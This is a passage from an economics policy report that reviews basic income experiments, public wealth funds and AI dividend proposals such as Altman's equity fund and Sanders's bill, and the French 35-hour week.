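Part of this fall in earnings was probably under-reporting. Families got more money if they reported lower earnings, while the control group had no such incentive. When researchers checked employers' records, the fall disappeared in Gary, as did nearly all of the fall among wives in Seattle and Denver. Leaving out the wives' share reduces the fall for couples in those two cities to about $1,070, or from 67 cents to 40 cents for each dollar of extra payment.

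The short length of the experiments biases the results in the opposite direction. In Seattle and Denver, some families were promised payments for five years instead of three. Husbands in the five-year group cut their hours by up to 13%, wives by up to 27% and single mothers by up to 32%. The reduction for husbands was about twice as large as in the three-year group. Burtless concludes that the experiments probably underestimate the effect of a generous permanent scheme. He adds, though, that a temporary scheme also encourages people to take time off before it ends, while doing so costs them less income.

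In *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, Riddell and Riddell (2021) re-examined the data on single parents and found that random assignment had failed in Gary and Seattle. This is a more basic problem, because the families who got payments differed from the control group from the start. Burtless's average for single mothers comes entirely from Gary and Seattle–Denver, which makes it the least reliable of his three. In Denver, and in a Canadian experiment in Manitoba, single parents who had been on welfare worked more once they moved to the negative income tax, as theory predicts for people whose old benefits shrank quickly when they earned.

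The Manitoba experiment, Mincome, ran in the mid-1970s. In Winnipeg it enrolled scattered families, as the American experiments did, but in the small town of Dauphin every family could claim. The guarantee there was about 60% of Canada's low-income line, and payments fell by 50 cents for each dollar a family earned. Widerquist, a political philosopher who has written a history of these experiments, says that at the time he wrote, Mincome was still the only trial in a rich country to cover a whole community. The Canadian government cancelled the project in 1980, before anyone had fully analysed the data.

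The Winnipeg families reduced their work by only a few per cent. Decades later, in *Basic Income in a Small Town* (2017), David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner used surveys from Dauphin to estimate that labour market participation there fell by about 11 percentage points. They attribute nearly a third of the fall to living in a town where everyone had the same offer. It may be easier to take a few months off when the neighbours can too. Dauphin is only one town, though, so its local economy could account for part of the result.

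### Finland's test of work incentives

The Finnish government replaced the basic unemployment benefit of 2,000 randomly chosen people with a tax-free €560 a month for 2017 and 2018. Participation was compulsory. The payment was about the same size as the benefit it replaced, so people without work had no more money than before (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021, *Removing Welfare Traps*). But recipients kept the €560 if they found a job, and they no longer had to look for one to receive it.

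For a full-time job at €2,000 a month, taxes and lost benefits took 65.5% of the wage in the control group and 42.5% in the basic income group. Taking the job therefore raised a person's income by about €690 a month in the control group and €1,150 in the basic income group. Yet in the first year, the basic income group worked only 1.5 days more than the control group, which worked 49 days, and the difference could be due to chance.

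The gap grew to 6.6 days in the second year, but in January 2018 the government had tightened the rules for unemployment benefits, which affected the control group more. The 6.6 days understates the effect of the basic income if the new rules pushed people in the control group into work, and overstates it if the rules discouraged them from looking.

Verho and colleagues think many recipients lacked the skills for jobs at the wages where the incentive to work improved most. Long-term unemployment was common among the recipients, and a third had only a basic education. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) reports that recipients were more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain than the control group.

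The Finnish trial is weak evidence that a UBI would not make people idle, because it did not give anyone more money for not working. It does count against the idea that a UBI would bring many unemployed people into work by removing the penalty for earning.

### Three years of cash in the United States and Germany

The American research organisation OpenResearch ran one of the largest and best trials of cash payments with no conditions. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their average household income before the trial was $29,900. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) combines surveys with employers' records and time diaries that participants kept on their phones. At the end of the trial, 96% of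 participants were still answering the main surveys.

In the January 2026 revision of the paper, the payments reduced the share of people in work by 4.1 percentage points and working time by 1.3 hours a week. These averages include people who had no job. Participants' individual income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year, or 5.4%. Their partners cut their hours by about as much as they did. For each dollar of payment, households earned about 28 cents less.

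Many reports still use the 2024 figures. *NBER Working Paper*, OpenResearch's summary of the first version, put the fall in participation at 2.0 points. The effect is 2.3 points in the surveys and 6.6 in the employers' records, which miss much freelance and gig work. The 4.1-point figure combines the two.

Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of jobs and no clear increase in education or new businesses, though recipients were more interested in starting a business. Their spells out of work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. Happiness rose in the first year and then returned to the control group's level. These results give little support to campaigners who present UBI as an investment that pays for itself, but the fall in work was also modest. The government lost only about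 4 cents in tax for each dollar paid out, mainly because people on low incomes pay little tax.

The German Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen paid €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* lists 122 recipients, but Bernhard and colleagues analyse 107, along with a control group of 1,580. All were 21 to 40, lived alone, and had a personal income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month when they applied. The payment raised recipients' annual income by 46% to 110%, so it was large enough for some of them to live on, at least frugally.

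Hardly anybody stopped working. The share with a job fell by 0.3 percentage points compared with the control group. According to WU Vienna, both experts and the public had expected a much bigger reduction in work. The Frankfurt School, which was also involved, compares the result with forecasts that employment would fall by up to 27%. Such forecasts matter for the cost. If taxable income fell by 27% in the American example, the tax rate needed to fund $1,000 a month would rise from 21% to 29%, before replacing the revenue lost from existing taxes.

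But the German and American results are closer than they appear from the headlines. Weekly hours fell by 1.3 in Germany too. With only 107 recipients, this could be chance, but the trial also can't rule out a fall in employment of up to 5 percentage points, a range that includes the American result. The share in full-time jobs fell by 5 percentage points, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that the government lost taxes and social insurance contributions worth about 7.5% of the payments, though this too is uncertain.

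### Many small American pilots

After 2017, many American cities and charities tried similar payments. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, American Enterprise Institute economists Corinth and Mayhew (2026) count 122 pilots that paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Thirty of them had a randomised control group and published results on employment. Across those thirty, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

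This average gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,000. Half of the thirty pilots had 151 recipients or fewer, and the typical pilot lost more than a third of its participants before the end. In the four largest, which had more than half of all the recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Large pilots can also be unreliable. The Los Angeles pilot had 3,202 recipients but lost 55% of its sample. Still, the results of the larger pilots, including the OpenResearch trial (one of the four), agree with older research on how people respond to extra income, so a small fall in employment is more believable than a small rise.

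### Whole villages in Kenya and artists in Ireland

The charity GiveDirectly has run the longest trial, in rural Kenya. It randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups. In 44 villages, every adult gets about $22.50 a month for twelve years. In another 80, adults got the same amount for two years, and in 71 they got about $500 at once. The remaining 100 got nothing.

*Universal Basic Income* (2023), by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, reports the results after about two years. People in the villages that received payments didn't work less in total, but they did less work for wages and more in their own small businesses. The twelve-year payments and the lump sums led to more new businesses than the two-year payments, although the twelve-year and two-year groups had received the same amount by then. The promise of future money seems to have made people more willing to invest, often by pooling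 their payments in savings clubs.

A UBI might not have the same effect in Germany. Many Kenyan villagers had ideas for a business but no money to start one, while a German with a steady job can usually borrow. In a poor village, the extra spending also creates customers for the new businesses.

Ireland's payment for artists is the only one of these trials that led to a lasting programme. From 2022, the government paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and other creative workers, whom it chose by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants. Recipients spent three to four more hours a week on their creative work than the control group did, and less time in other jobs. In its budget for 2026, the government decided to replace the pilot with a permanent scheme, and in February 2026 it announced 2,000 new places, each of which pays the same €325 a week for three years.

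The artists are unusual in that they already had badly paid work they wanted to do, and the payment let them do more of it. Their total hours are a poor guide to what a warehouse worker would do with €325 a week, but they show that people can cut back on other paid work without becoming idle.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Who got the money | Payment | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
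| US negative income tax | mostly poor families | guarantee that shrank with earnings | mostly 3 years | hours −7% for husbands, −17% for wives and single mothers |
| Mincome, Dauphin | a whole town | guarantee that shrank with earnings | about 3 years | participation −11 points |
| Finland | unemployed people | €560 a month instead of benefits | 2 years | +1.5 days in the first year, may be chance |
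| OpenResearch | low-income adults under 41 | $1,000 a month | 3 years | employment −4.1 points, −1.3 hours a week |
| Germany | single people under 41, mostly in work | €1,200 a month | 3 years | employment −0.3 points, −1.3 hours a week, both may be chance |
| Kenya | whole villages | $22.50 a month | 2 or 12 years | no fall in total work |
| Ireland | artists | €325 a week | 3 years | more creative work, less other work |

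Withdrawing the payment as families earned more probably explains much of why earnings fell further in the old American experiments than in the new one. Households in the OpenResearch trial gave up 28 cents of earnings for each dollar they received. In Seattle and Denver, the figure was at least 40 cents, even after the correction for wives' earnings. Those families' payments shrank by about 50 cents for each dollar they earned, while the OpenResearch payments did not shrink at all. A real UBI would fall somewhere in between, because of the tax that pays for it.

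Poverty affected how people responded to the money in more than one way. Kenyan villagers used it to start earning, and Finns who had been out of work for years couldn't easily find jobs, even though working had become more worthwhile. Among the Americans, people above the poverty line reduced their earnings more than people below it. People without a degree and people in their twenties also cut back more, though Vivalt and colleagues treat these comparisons as tentative. Trials limited to the poor may therefore understate how much average earners would cut back if they got the same money. Under a real UBI, though, many average earners would gain little or nothing after tax.

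How long the payments last probably has a large effect on how much people work. Someone who leaves a good job for a three-year payment has to find another job afterwards, with a gap to explain. In the OpenResearch trial, the fall in work grew over time, then seemed to shrink as the last payment approached, when participants were also doing more to find jobs. Results from the five-year group in Seattle and Denver suggest that people take more time off when the money will last. In Kenya, the promise of long-term payments had the opposite effect, because people used it to invest.

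Scattered recipients also face an unchanged labour market, in which most jobs still have fixed hours. If the whole workforce received the money, more people would ask for shorter weeks, and employers might start to offer them. The only evidence on this from a rich country comes from Dauphin, where the response was bigger than among scattered recipients.

### What the trials leave out

No trial has taxed its participants to fund the payments. The negative income tax experiments came closest because they reduced payments as income rose, but families above the break-even income paid nothing extra. In the American example, everyone who earns money would pay a new 21% tax. To test that, a trial would have to charge the tax to a random group of well-paid people, who would be unlikely to volunteer. The Finnish government originally wanted to include people with jobs in its trial, but the tax authority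 said it couldn't change their taxes in time.

A trial also cannot promise money for life. Even twelve years of payments is short for a 25-year-old deciding whether to learn a trade. Alaska's yearly dividend is permanent but much too small to live on.

Effects on wages and prices are equally hard to test. Cleaning might have to pay more if millions of people could refuse unpleasant jobs, and theatres might pay even less than they do now if people accepted lower wages for pleasant work. Rents could rise where landlords know every tenant has another $1,000 a month and nobody can quickly build more homes. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), by Dennis Egger and colleagues, found very little inflation after GiveDirectly paid poor households across hundreds of Kenyan villages about $1,000 each. But those villages had spare capacity, and the money came from abroad. A tax-funded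 UBI would move spending from some people to others, so general inflation is less likely than higher prices for the things poorer people buy.

All the trials also took place in economies with jobs, so none of them followed people who had only a basic income to live on and no prospect of a wage. Most participants kept working, and the others could go back to work. If AI took over most tasks, far more people would depend on the payment, and for much longer. A worker who earned $1,000 a week would go from $52,000 a year to $12,000 after losing the job.

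Whether people work less when they receive a basic income, the main question in the trials, would also matter less in a post-work economy. When people work less today, the economy loses what they would have produced, and the government loses the taxes they would have paid. If machines could do the work just as well, output would hardly change, and a government that taxed capital instead of wages would lose little revenue.

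### Enough money to work a little less

The trials are somewhat reassuring about the labour condition for a post-work economy. If a government paid people a modest income now, while it still needed most of them to work, they probably would not leave their jobs in large numbers. The trials are less reassuring about a generous, permanent payment, because people cut back their work more in the five-year group and in Dauphin, and nobody has tested a full living income together with the tax to fund it.

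The same results show that these payments fall far short of the income condition. Participants in the OpenResearch trial worked a little over an hour less a week, and most of them still needed a wage to pay the rent. People who cite this small fall in work as proof that a UBI is safe, and also say that a UBI would free people from work, are usually talking about payments of different sizes. The evidence supports the claim that $1,000 a month is safe, but counts against the claim that it would free people from work.

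A larger payment wouldn't appear by itself. Even in the outcome most favourable to the emergence view, where growth makes a living income affordable at a low tax rate, a legislature still has to vote for the tax and keep raising the payment. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than their own income. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, published on the website of a network that promotes basic income, Mureithi (2026) has a similar worry that technology companies might use the promise of a payment to win acceptance for automation while keeping the ownership and most of the gains. People who no longer earn wages would have to defend their income through politics alone, unless they also owned part of the capital it came from.

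## Public funds and dividends from automation

A public fund would make everyone an owner of capital without requiring them to save from their wages. The government acquires shares or other assets, holds them, and pays out part of the return. If it owns shares in companies that gain from automation, the payment is an automation dividend. Alaska has paid a similar dividend since 1982 from a fund built with oil revenue.

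### From assets to payments

A government can build up a fund by saving the revenue from a natural resource, as Alaska and Norway did. It can also require companies to give the fund new shares. If a company with 100 shares gives the fund 25 new ones, the fund owns 20% of the company, and an investor who had 10% now has 8%. The company pays no cash. Otherwise the government has to buy assets with tax revenue, including revenue from automation taxes, or with borrowed money. A government that borrows at 4% to buy shares that return 7% keeps 3%, and it loses money in years when share prices fall.

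A fund that earns 7% a year when inflation is 3% can pay out 4% a year forever without shrinking in real terms. With $100,000, it earns $7,000, keeps $3,000 to offset inflation, and pays out $4,000. Share prices can fall by a third in a year, so many funds base the payment on the fund's average value over several years.

Politicians who are short of money can sell a fund's assets, spend its returns on something else, or stop paying into it. They can also make it invest in companies they favour. A constitution can forbid them to sell the assets, but the returns are harder to protect.

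### Alaska's dividend

In 1969, Alaska sold drilling rights around Prudhoe Bay for $900 million, several times its annual budget, and spent the money within a few years. Many residents thought the state had wasted it. In 1976, voters amended the constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income would go into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but not spend it.

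The amendment doesn't mention a dividend. Jay Hammond, then governor, wanted one partly to protect the fund, because people who got a cheque every year would object if politicians tried to spend the money. His first version paid more to long-standing residents, and the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. The state then paid $1,000 to every resident, including children. For the next three decades it used a formula that paid out about half of the fund's average annual income over five years. The dividend ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015.

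In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied how Alaska's dividend affected work. Since every Alaskan could get the money, they compared the state with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had closely followed Alaska's before payments began in 1982. The share of people with a job didn't change, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

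Jones and Marinescu suggest that Alaska's dividend led some people to work less, while the money Alaskans spent locally created jobs for others. A trial with scattered recipients can't measure that job creation. The dividend also has no end date, so it provides useful evidence that a permanent payment to a whole population need not reduce employment. But the payment is too small to live on, and Alaskans pay no extra tax to fund it.

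The dividend became a political problem when the oil price collapsed after 2014. Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, so most of its budget had depended on oil. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator sued, but in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula didn't bind the legislature, which has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending.

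A 2018 law then allowed the state to draw about 5% of the fund's average value each year for public services and dividends combined. The law doesn't set how much goes to each, so legislators now weigh the dividend against schools and roads every spring. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, lists the payments from 2022 on in its findings.

| Year | Dividend per person |
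|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the Alaska Permanent Fund has more than $89 billion. That is about $120,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents, so the 2025 dividend paid out less than 1% of the fund. The old formula would have paid well over $3,000 per person.

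Hammond was right about the principal, which is still there. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But the dividend remained open to cuts. A $1,000 cut takes as much from a child in a poor village as from an oil executive, whereas an income tax would have cost the executive far more.

### Norway's fund pays no dividend

Norway puts the state's net income from oil and gas into its Government Pension Fund Global, which parliament set up in 1990. The central bank invests all of it abroad, mostly in shares, and the fund now owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. At the end of 2025 it was worth more than $2 trillion, or over $350,000 for each Norwegian.

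Norway's government moves about 3% of its oil fund into the state budget each year instead of sending any of the money to citizens. The transfer covers roughly a quarter of government spending. The main parties accept the 3% guideline, which has held up well since 2001, although it isn't in the constitution and the government exceeded it during the pandemic. Norway also has high taxes, so a fall in the oil price doesn't force the government to choose between preserving the fund and paying for schools.

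Three per cent of the fund's $350,000 per person is $10,500 a year, so Norway is one of a handful of countries that could pay everybody something close to the $12,000 a year in many UBI proposals. It spends the money on services and benefits instead. There is a good case for this, since health care is worth most to people who are ill, while a dividend pays the healthy and the rich just as much. But a Norwegian who doesn't want a job has no claim to an income from the fund. Even very large public wealth doesn't meet the income condition for a post-work economy until a government decides to pay people an income from it.

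### Universal basic capital compared with a basic income

Universal basic capital (UBC) gives every person a right to part of the income from capital. In the short run, it can give people the same income as a UBI. In the earlier example of ten households, a 30% tax on capital income funded a payment of 5.4 to each household after automation. A public fund that owned 30% of the capital would pay them the same amount.

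Universal basic capital (UBC) and universal basic income (UBI) can diverge in value as the economy grows. Growiec and colleagues point out that UBC follows the capital stock without any indexation, while somebody has to keep raising a cash payment. If capital income grows by 7% a year but the legislature raises the UBI by only 4%, the UBI shrinks relative to capital income every year.

| | Now | After 20 years |
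|---|---|---|
| Payment from owning 30% of capital | 5.4 | 20.9 |
| Cash payment | 5.4 | 11.8 |
| Cash payment as a share of capital income | 30% | 17% |

This can happen without anyone voting for a cut. Under UBC, owners of capital also have less to gain from hiding their income or moving it abroad, though Growiec and colleagues call this part of their argument speculative. UBC is the only policy they compare that changes who owns the capital, while the others only redistribute the income.

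The automatic indexation is limited, because a fund keeps its share of the country's capital only if it reinvests as fast as other owners do. If the fund earns 7% and pays out 5%, it grows by 2% a year, and if the country's capital grows by 5% a year, the fund's share halves in 24 years. To prevent this, the fund could pay out less, or the government could keep adding new shares to it. The dividend is also politically vulnerable. Alaska's legislature has cut its dividend from capital as easily as it could have cut a UBI.

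Putting the shares in people's own names might protect them better, because a government that took them would be taking private property. In the opinion piece *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, Scott Stanford complains that the current American proposals all end with the government owning the equity. But individual ownership creates a different risk, that people will sell their shares.

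### Why people can't be free to sell their shares

At a 4% return, a right to $12,000 a year is worth $300,000. Someone with urgent debts might sell it for much less and then need a job again. The buyer would collect two incomes. After enough sales, ownership would be about as concentrated as before. Growiec and colleagues therefore conclude that universal basic capital (UBC) would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer or accumulate their holdings.

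In 1992, Russia gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were poor, inflation was very high, and nobody knew what the vouchers would be worth, so large numbers sold them for a little cash. Company managers and a few investors ended up with much of Russian industry.

John Roemer, an American economist whom Growiec and colleagues cite as a forerunner of UBC, worked out a compromise in the 1990s. Every adult would receive coupons to invest in companies. People could swap one company's shares for another's but never sell them for money, and their holdings would return to the state when they died. Share prices would still show which companies were doing well. The drawback of banning sales is that nobody can use the $300,000 to buy a house or start a business, even when that would be sensible.

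### A fund of $102 trillion

Paying all 340 million Americans, including children, $12,000 each would cost $4.08 trillion a year. At a 4% return, a fund would need $102 trillion to cover this. The World Bank put the value of all listed American companies at about $62 trillion at the end of 2024. Even if that value had since risen by 50%, to about $93 trillion, a fund that owned all of these companies would be too small.

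American corporations, including many that aren't listed on a stock exchange, pay roughly $2 trillion a year in dividends, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Divided equally among US residents, that comes to about $5,900 each. Much of it already goes to pension funds, so not all of it is available for a new purpose.

The world's sovereign wealth funds together hold a little over $15 trillion, according to the Sanders bill's summary. Saving each year would help, but slowly. If the United States put 1% of its national income (about $300 billion) into a fund every year, and the fund earned 4% above inflation and paid out nothing, it would have about $17 trillion after thirty years. It could then pay each person just under $2,000 a year.

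If transformative AI made American companies ten times as valuable as they were in 2024, the fund would need to own only about a sixth of their shares. Those shares would also cost ten times as much, which is probably the best argument for acquiring them before the growth comes. But a government that buys now because it expects transformative AI will lose heavily if investors have been too optimistic.

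### Altman's equity fund

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set out the most detailed early plan for a fund to share the wealth created by AI. Companies above a certain size would give an American Equity Fund 2.5% of their market value in new shares every year, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to every citizen over 18.

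Altman expected about $13,500 per adult each year after a decade. His assumptions give almost exactly that:

| | Companies | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion |
| After doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion |
| After a 15% fall caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion |
| Yearly levy at 2.5% | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Per adult (250 million) | $8,500 | $5,100 |

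Altman's plan can make large payments without a $102 trillion fund because it hands out the levy itself instead of investing it and paying out the return. This makes it work more like a wealth tax than like the Alaskan fund. Most of the payment would come as shares, so a person without a wage would have to sell them to buy food. Altman would forbid people to sell or borrow against future payments, but not to sell shares they already have, so ownership would never spread if most people sold theirs to the rich each year.

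Altman foresaw that companies might move abroad, so he would tax them according to how much of their revenue comes from the United States. They might also pay cash out to shareholders instead of investing it, which he regarded as the larger problem. He wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rate, so that voters couldn't keep raising it to give themselves more money. The full rate would apply only once the economy had grown by 50%.

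### The turn to public wealth funds in 2026

By spring 2026, Altman had become less confident in UBI. Weeks, who writes a newsletter on the subject, quotes him as saying that a fixed cash payment won't meet the need and that he now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities". In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) had proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the plan leaves open where the first assets would come from. OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory", and Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* dismisses the paper as marketing.

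Under universal basic compute, an older idea of Altman's, everybody would get a slice of the computing power behind a future model to use, resell or give away, as Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* reports. If the slice is a fixed number of tokens, it loses 90% of its value when the price of tokens falls by 90%. A fixed share of the hardware would keep much more of its value, because hardware stays scarce in Growiec and colleagues' model. But most people need money for rent and groceries more than they need computing time, so they would sell their share, and a cash dividend from the same hardware would save them that step.

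Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had also privately pitched a government stake in OpenAI to administration officials well before Sanders announced his bill in June. President Trump took an interest, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) notes that no legal mechanism for it existed. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) gives industry estimates of a 1% to 5% stake, in donated shares, and says Congress would probably have to approve it.

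According to reports in July, the stake under discussion was 5% of OpenAI. Morin (2026) values that stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. At a 4% return, it would pay each American $5 a year. Under Altman's plan, other leading AI developers would give similar stakes, but even ten companies of OpenAI's size would raise the payment to only $50 a year.

Sanders wants far more. His bill would make companies with over $200 million a year in AI revenue issue enough new shares for the public to own half of each. It covers data centres, chips and advanced robots as well as AI models. If a company later issued more shares, it would have to issue matching shares to the fund.

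LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* estimates the public's half at $7 trillion. The bill sets the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's value, or about $1,030 per person at that estimate. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes this as a dividend paid directly to Americans, but the bill would also let Congress spend the money on health care, education or housing. Alaska's legislators have had a similar choice between dividends and public spending since 2018.

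Dividends would also provide little cash for the payout. Large technology companies such as Nvidia, Alphabet and Meta pay dividends of well under 1% of their share price, and OpenAI pays none. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to fund the payout, so the rest would have to come from voluntary sales or another source. LPE Project thinks a fund this large could sell shares regularly without losing its influence. But a fund that started with half of a company and sold 5% of its holding every year would own only 30% of the company after ten years.

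### Amodei, Byrne and the windfall clause

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, treats a permanent payment as a last resort in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He calls lasting job losses undesirable and dangerous, and first wants governments to slow them with wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour anyway, he expects a significant part of the workforce to need long-term income support. He mentions a universal basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and universal capital accounts as another possibility, but does not say how large either should be. A capital gains tax has a drawback as a source of funding because owners usually pay it only when they sell their assets.

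Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). The fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps a company create value. AI companies in Britain, for example, badly need electricity. Another 315 data-centre projects have applied to connect to the grid, and firms such as Microsoft face connection dates as late as 2033. A faster connection is therefore worth paying for, much as access to the Prudhoe Bay oil field was.

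Byrne's aim is to get British firms to adopt AI faster, not to end compulsory work. He worries that the public will resist if it sees nothing in return. In a King's College London poll that he cites, 65% of people thought the economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% thought everyone would share them fairly.

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues describe a binding contract in which a company agrees to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed a set fraction of world output. This needs no legislation. In one illustrative schedule, the company gives 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profit would give $9 billion from the first band and $200 billion from the second,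 or about $25 for each person in the world.

Companies may be willing to sign the contract because they will probably never have to pay. For the same reason, they may try to get out of it if the profits do arrive. OpenAI made a related promise in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. The AI Pledge for Humanity is weaker still because it sets no amount. Its signatories, who include the economist Vernon Smith and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, promise to invest "meaningfully" from their AI earnings in making a dividend real.

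| Proposal | Source of the money | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | 2.5% levy on companies and land | $13,500 per adult after ten years |
| Sanders | half of large AI companies | about $1,030 per person |
| OpenAI stake | 5% of one company | about $5 per person |
| Windfall clause | one company with $2 trillion in profit | about $25 per person worldwide |

Only Altman's first plan would provide close to an income people could live on, by taxing nearly all large companies and private land. AI companies alone aren't yet valuable enough to fund such an income.

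### If the profits are small or go abroad

AI might transform the economy without making AI companies very profitable. If several companies sell similar models, competition could push prices down to the cost of running them, and the gains would go to the firms and households that use AI. A fund that owned only AI developers would then miss most of the gains. This is a good reason to invest across the whole economy, as Norway does and as OpenAI's paper suggests, even though it is easier to win voters' support for a levy on a few AI companies.

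Foreign ownership is harder to deal with. The New Statesman argues that Britain can't begin the American debate about public stakes because it has so few AI companies. Growiec and colleagues note that when capital income flows abroad, inequality at home may fall, but only because the country as a whole is poorer. A government can still tax foreign companies on their sales in its country, and Growiec and colleagues cite a proposal to base companies' contributions to a UBC fund on those sales. It can also bargain over data centres on its own soil, as Byrne suggests. Or it can buy foreign shares, as Norway did with its oil money, but most countries would need to raise taxes or borrow to do so.

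### A government that owns what it regulates

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict of interest. A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it stops that company from releasing a dangerous model. This is a practical concern, since eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* mentions that the US government forced Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models in 2026. If a similar restriction cut the value of Sanders's fund by 20%, each American's payment would fall from about $1,030 to $824.

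Altman counts it as an advantage that everyone who owns shares wants the companies to do well. This incentive would be an advantage for most economic policy, but it could be a serious drawback for safety rules, particularly if people had no other income. A fund that owned thousands of companies would reduce the conflict between income and safety, since restricting one developer would barely change the payment. Taxes don't remove the conflict either, because a government that relies on corporation tax also loses revenue when it restricts its most profitable companies.

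Weeks makes a related objection to schemes that companies run, such as credits for computing power. She thinks these schemes could replace citizens' rights with dependence on a corporation. A company can change its terms much more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

### Dividends without votes

A dividend gives people money but no say over what the companies do, including how fast they automate and whom they lay off. According to Better Than Random's *Wind of change*, the US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 in exchange for grants, but got no board seat or voting rights. A 5% stake in OpenAI would give its holder little influence even with voting rights. In Altman's 2021 plan, citizens would hold shares directly, but 250 million people with small holdings are unlikely to outvote a founder.

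Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's half of the shares and appoint as many directors as it could. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. Four is a majority, so a party that held Congress and the presidency could gain a great deal of power over every large AI company at once, in addition to the government's power to regulate them.

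Public control could also reduce the dividend. Under the bill, the fund's directors may put worker welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of a company's financial interests. That might mean slower automation and fewer layoffs, which would help people who still have jobs but leave less for people who live on the dividend.

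## Shorter working hours by law and by agreement

Shorter working hours have a much longer record than automation dividends or a basic income. Governments and unions have shortened the working week for whole countries and industries.

### What a shorter week costs

If working hours are cut and weekly pay stays the same, hourly pay rises. When France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35, keeping weekly pay the same required an 11.4% rise in hourly pay (39/35 = 1.114). Going from 40 hours to 32 requires a 25% rise.

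If a worker who earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week moves to 32 hours at the same weekly pay, hourly pay rises by 25%. The employer loses nothing if output per hour also rises by 25%, because the wages in each unit of output stay the same. At 2% productivity growth a year, that takes about 11 years, and weekly pay would have to stay flat, after inflation, for all of them. If the worker had kept working 40 hours and taken the whole gain as money, weekly pay would be $1,250.

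If the working week gets shorter before productivity catches up, somebody has to cover the difference. Owners can accept lower profits, customers can pay higher prices, or the government can subsidise wages. Employers can also cut jobs or get people to work harder in the remaining hours. In France, several of these happened at once.

### France's 35-hour week

The French government announced its cut in working hours in 1998, hoping that employers would hire more people to fill the missing hours. Firms with more than 20 employees had to switch by January 2000 and smaller ones by January 2002. Firms that switched could claim payroll tax cuts of up to 11%, according to *Cornell study finds France's shorter workweek had unequal effects on workers* (2026). The tax cuts were aimed at low-paid jobs.

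*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) uses the two deadlines to estimate the law's effects. It compares firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997, before the announcement, with firms that had 10 to 18, and follows both groups until 2001. *France cut the workweek to 35 hours to boost hiring* (Miller, 2026) reports that by then the 35-hour week was 35 percentage points more common among the larger firms, and their average week was two hours shorter. Some small firms had switched early and some larger ones hadn't switched, which kept the gap from being wider.

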